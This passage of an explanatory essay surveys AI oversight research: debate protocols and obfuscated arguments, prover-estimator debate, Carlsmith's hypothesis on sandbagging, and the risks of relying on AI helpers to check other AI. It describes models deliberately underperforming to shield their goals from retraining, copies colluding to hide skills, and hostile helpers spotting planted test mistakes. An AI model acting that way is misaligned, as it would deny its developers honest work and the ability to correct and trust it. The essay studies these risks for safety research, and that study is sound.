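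*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a software example to explain how someone could judge work that would take far too long to read. One AI writes a large change to a company's software, and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function gives the wrong result, and the first AI defends the function by going through it step by step. The critic then objects to a single step, which relies on code from a shared library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the whole dispute by looking up the version number.

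In theory, this lets debate settle questions well beyond NP. In an NP problem, the evaluator must be able to check the whole certificate, whereas the judge of a debate follows only the disputed part of an argument. If every claim rests on two smaller claims and the debaters go down forty levels, the full argument contains about a trillion of the smallest claims (2⁴⁰), but the judge has to decide only one of them. Debate can also handle claims that something doesn't exist. If one debater says the delivery firm has no route under 1,000 kilometres, the other can win by producing one.

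The original debate proposal showed that a judge with limited computing power could use debate to get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that they extended the result to NEXP, where even the proofs may be exponentially long, by adding cross-examination. This lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent about what an earlier statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

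Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that realistic debaters could reliably support only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. Most of the theoretical gain therefore disappears under the original rules.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but did not solve what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

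They illustrate this with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a standard test, which detects that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, so nearly every claim the judge examines will be true. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing. In the physics debates, they couldn't find any such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

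In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports their answer. They repeat this with many independent claims. If the answer is wrong, the chance that 20 such claims are all true is about one in a million (2⁻²⁰), so at least one is almost certainly false. The debater doesn't know which one, so they can't reveal it.

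Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones may be long too. An expert may reach an answer quickly using concepts and experience the judge lacks, but need a huge argument to explain it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI. An argument may be short in the form the AI uses, but too long for the AI to write out in a form a human could judge. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano drew up, the debaters had reached about 30 claims before covering half of it, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

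One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument anyway. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed such a debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. An honest debater with realistic computing power can always win it, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But this approach gives up much of what made debate attractive. In the software example, whoever wrote the code would have to document it so fully that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

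### Estimating where the flaw might be

In the newer proposal, prover-estimator debate, the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judges the claim that remains. Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, and larger errors are worth more points.

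Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among four and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error falls to about 6 points, and in the round after that to less than 2. Alice can't exploit Bob's uncertainty because she is as uncertain as he is.

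An honest Alice can still beat a dishonest Bob. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he must either contradict himself in a later round or keep giving false estimates until the human judge exposes him. The points available grow with each round, so Alice wins more when she catches him than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove versions of both results, but the proof for honest provers depends heavily on an assumption they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 50 are wrong is at most 20%, even if the errors tend to occur together. That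 is four times 5%, so the argument is 4-stable. A proof with 100 essential steps is less stable, with a ρ of 100. Even if each step has just a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof is certain to fail if exactly one step is always wrong and nobody knows which.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Like the checkability rule, it gives up useful outputs to keep out harmful ones. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

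In their forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that a stable argument always exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent, which is one of the fuzzy tasks that make safety assessments difficult.

The proposal has other requirements:

- An honest Alice has to know the answers to her own subclaims. An expert's hunch isn't enough if the expert can't also answer the smaller questions beneath it.
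- Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the argument fails if Alice is much stronger.
- Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof's limit on the computing power Bob needs grows about eightfold with each subclaim she adds.
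- The human judge has to be right in the last round. Another commenter worried that Alice could exploit a consistent human bias, and Irving agreed that this is a big issue.

The last requirement is easy to underestimate, because a person may misjudge even a prescribed check and an honest model may fail to adequately answer a legitimate question (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). The paper's proof also covers only average results over many questions. According to the proof, training should favour honest debaters, but the judge could still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question, such as whether to adopt the ministry's plan.

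Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought the paper's title was a bit misleading, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples that had originally worried her. She didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from a faulty definition of stability. Nobody yet knows how often important questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest question for experiments is how to design a practical training method.

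### From S to S+

Carlsmith has suggested a more general way to enlarge the set of checkable tasks. Let S be the tasks whose results people can check without help from AI. If people can get AI to do these tasks well, they can use it to help check harder work, which expands the checkable set to S+. AI that does the tasks in S+ may then help people check a still larger set, S++, and so on.

Finding security holes is a good example of a task in S. If an AI says it has found one in a bank's software, engineers can test the claim by trying to break in that way. Once they have an AI that is very good at this, they can use it on software that no human team could review thoroughly. They still couldn't be certain the software was safe, but they would have much better evidence than before.

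This works only if the AI makes a real effort. Performing below its ability is called "sandbagging". Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a model to do a task if it is capable of the task and they can check whether it has done it. The hypothesis covers misaligned models that strongly prefer to fail, but not wildly superhuman ones.

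He borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose a computer's owners don't know how to hack it, and only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on the screen. A model could do this, but it wants to do this less than anything else. If the hypothesis is true, the owners can probably train the model to produce the banana.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the skill, and training changes the model itself. Shulman compares the model with a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who had to do useful work to keep his job. The spy could keep his loyalties because nobody adjusted his brain slightly after every result to make useful work more likely. Developers do something like this to a model, so holding back may be much harder for it.

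The main argument against it is that developers need a success to reward. If the model hacks the computer once in a thousand attempts, ten thousand attempts will produce about ten successes for training to reinforce. If it deliberately fails every time, all its attempts get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. The owners can't demonstrate a successful attack either, because they don't know how to carry one out.

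Carlsmith also considers a weaker hypothesis that covers only tasks people can already do themselves. For these, developers can demonstrate the task and train the model to copy them. He thinks this might discourage sandbagging on other tasks too, because the model may not know what people, or their other AI systems, can do. Sandbagging may therefore be too risky, because failing on purpose at a task somebody can demonstrate could lead developers to retrain the model and change the goals it was trying to protect.

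Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument depends on what the model believes as well as on the power of training. A group of models that could coordinate might all hide the same skill, much like the genies in Christiano's scheme. Carlsmith also mentions that a model might learn to influence its own training, in which case even demonstrations might not work. He is unsure whether the hypothesis is true and thinks researchers should investigate it.

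A commenter objected that the hypothesis may be false, or true by definition, depending on what "capable" means. It is true by definition if a model counts as capable of a task only when developers can quickly train it to do that task. But suppose $1,000 of training gets a model to succeed half the time and $1 million gets it to 95%. It isn't obvious whether the longer training revealed a hidden skill or taught a new one.

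Another commenter proposed that a model counts as capable of a task if training on at most 1,000 good demonstrations would get it to start doing the task, even if nobody could produce those demonstrations. Developers could spend far more than that training would cost to bring out the skill, perhaps 1% of the cost of the model's original training. This makes the hypothesis a real claim, because developers have to bring out the skill without the demonstrations. The commenter noted that the approach becomes impractical for a long list of skills, since testing 1,000 skills at 1% each would cost ten times as much as the original training. Developers might instead train the model not to sandbag on ten skills and hope that it stops sandbagging on the rest.

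### Trusting the helpers

The meaning of "checkable" changes as people rely more on AI help. At first, an output is checkable if people can check it by themselves. By S++, it may count as checkable if people can check it using AI systems that they checked with help from earlier AI systems. The rule then excludes far fewer tasks, but the evaluator is no longer independent of AI.

Some kinds of AI help with checking outputs require more trust than others. People can confirm a faulty line of code or a counterexample for themselves, even if a hostile AI pointed it out. But if an AI reports "I read all ten million lines and found nothing wrong", they need to know that it was able to find the faults and that this wasn't one of the rare exceptions to Carlsmith's hypothesis. Accepting an output often depends on a report like that, so evaluators must again judge an AI's motives.

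Mistakes can also build up from one stage to the next. Suppose each stage independently has a 2% chance of approving helpers with a serious hidden flaw. After ten stages, the chance that at least one has done so is about 18%. If flawed helpers are worse at noticing flaws in their successors, the chance would be higher.

Prover-estimator debate needs Bob, the estimator, to know what Alice, the prover, knows, which is easiest to ensure if they are copies of one model. But copies are likely to share blind spots and may find it easier to cooperate against people. An unrelated model may be more independent but miss something that only Alice understands. People could use both kinds of helper, but this would take more resources and would still miss any flaw that neither could find.

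Evaluators can test their helpers by planting mistakes and counting how many the helpers find. Kirchner and colleagues suggest their sneaky prover could supply subtle mistakes for training AI critics. Such tests would reveal careless or incompetent helpers, but they might not expose a hostile one that could recognise a planted mistake.

### Obeying the rule alone

Following the checkability rule puts a developer at a disadvantage to rivals who ignore it. The developer's models are less accurate, debates and helpers need extra computing, and people have to spend time on reviews. The developer also has to turn down work that it can't check.

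But the legibility tax doesn't always make the legible model less valuable. Suppose, using Kim and Lee's figures, that one model answers 60 of every 100 questions correctly and another answers 80, and that customers can easily and perfectly tell which of the first model's answers are right but can't check the second's at all. If a right answer is worth $10, the first model is worth $600, because customers throw away its 40 wrong answers. The second is worth $800 minus the damage from the 20 wrong answers that customers unknowingly use. The legible model is therefore worth more if each wrong answer does more than $10 of damage.

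Real checks are imperfect and cost money, but the example suggests that banks and hospitals might willingly pay for legibility. Customers will be less willing if mistakes cost little, if the harm appears years later, or if it falls on somebody else. A hostile AI seizing power would mostly harm people other than the customer, so customers can't be expected to pay enough to prevent it.

In one online exchange, two people disagreed about how much a cautious developer would lose. One wanted AI to act slowly and reversibly, so that people could check its actions and undo them. If someone asked such an AI to cure cancer and its plan would kill everyone, people could at least stop it before it acted. This person thought these limits would eliminate about 95% of the problems at a fairly modest commercial cost. Developers could start with simple tasks that are quick to check, then let the AI work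 faster on those tasks as they gained confidence.

The sceptic thought this was unrealistic, because many profitable uses of AI need fast or irreversible action, and leaving time for a person to double-check makes everything expensive. People might also fail to stop a bad plan because they didn't understand it. In the sceptic's experience of automation in industry, most of the value lies in rare and difficult cases, so solving 95% of the problems might produce less than 10% of the value, or even 1%. Solving that 95% might remove just as little of the risk, if the remaining 5% included deadly failures too rare to appear in tests.

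The defender agreed that most of the value usually lies in the difficult cases, but expected people to keep making progress on them. An AI that was safe 95% of the time could help design one that was safe 99% of the time, and so on, similar to the step from S to S+. The sceptic suspected that the gains might shrink instead, from 95% to 96% and then to 96.5%. If each gain were half the one before, the safety rate would never pass 97%.

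The sceptic compared the plan to asking a Korean-speaking friend for translation help using a Korean dictionary that is 95% accurate. If the request itself contains one of the errors, the friend may help with the wrong thing, and you can't discover the mistake from the dictionary. To make progress, you need another source of correct answers. The defender replied that people can get these by trying things and checking whether the AI does what they wanted, and can unplug it and start again if it doesn't. That is a good reply for tasks where failures show up quickly and people survive them, but not for the ministry's plan.

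Another participant in the discussion suggested separating speed from unpredictability. In large companies and armies, senior people make broad plans slowly, and those below them carry out instructions quickly. Similarly, an advanced AI could make the plans and a simpler one carry them out. People would check the instructions passed between them, which would take far less work than checking every action. The sceptic objected that readable instructions can still have surprising results, as programmers find when they run code even though they understand every line. Trading firms can shut down a fast system when the market moves too much, but only because they know from theory or earlier losses that such moves are a sign of trouble.

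If only one developer follows the rule, people also get little protection from the outputs of less careful developers. If a rival's AI designs an organism that escapes and destroys crops, farmers lose those crops even though another company declined the job. The cautious developer may also lose customers, and with them the money to improve its checking methods. It could help more by making those methods cheap to use and giving them away, because rivals have less reason to ignore the rule if following it costs almost nothing.
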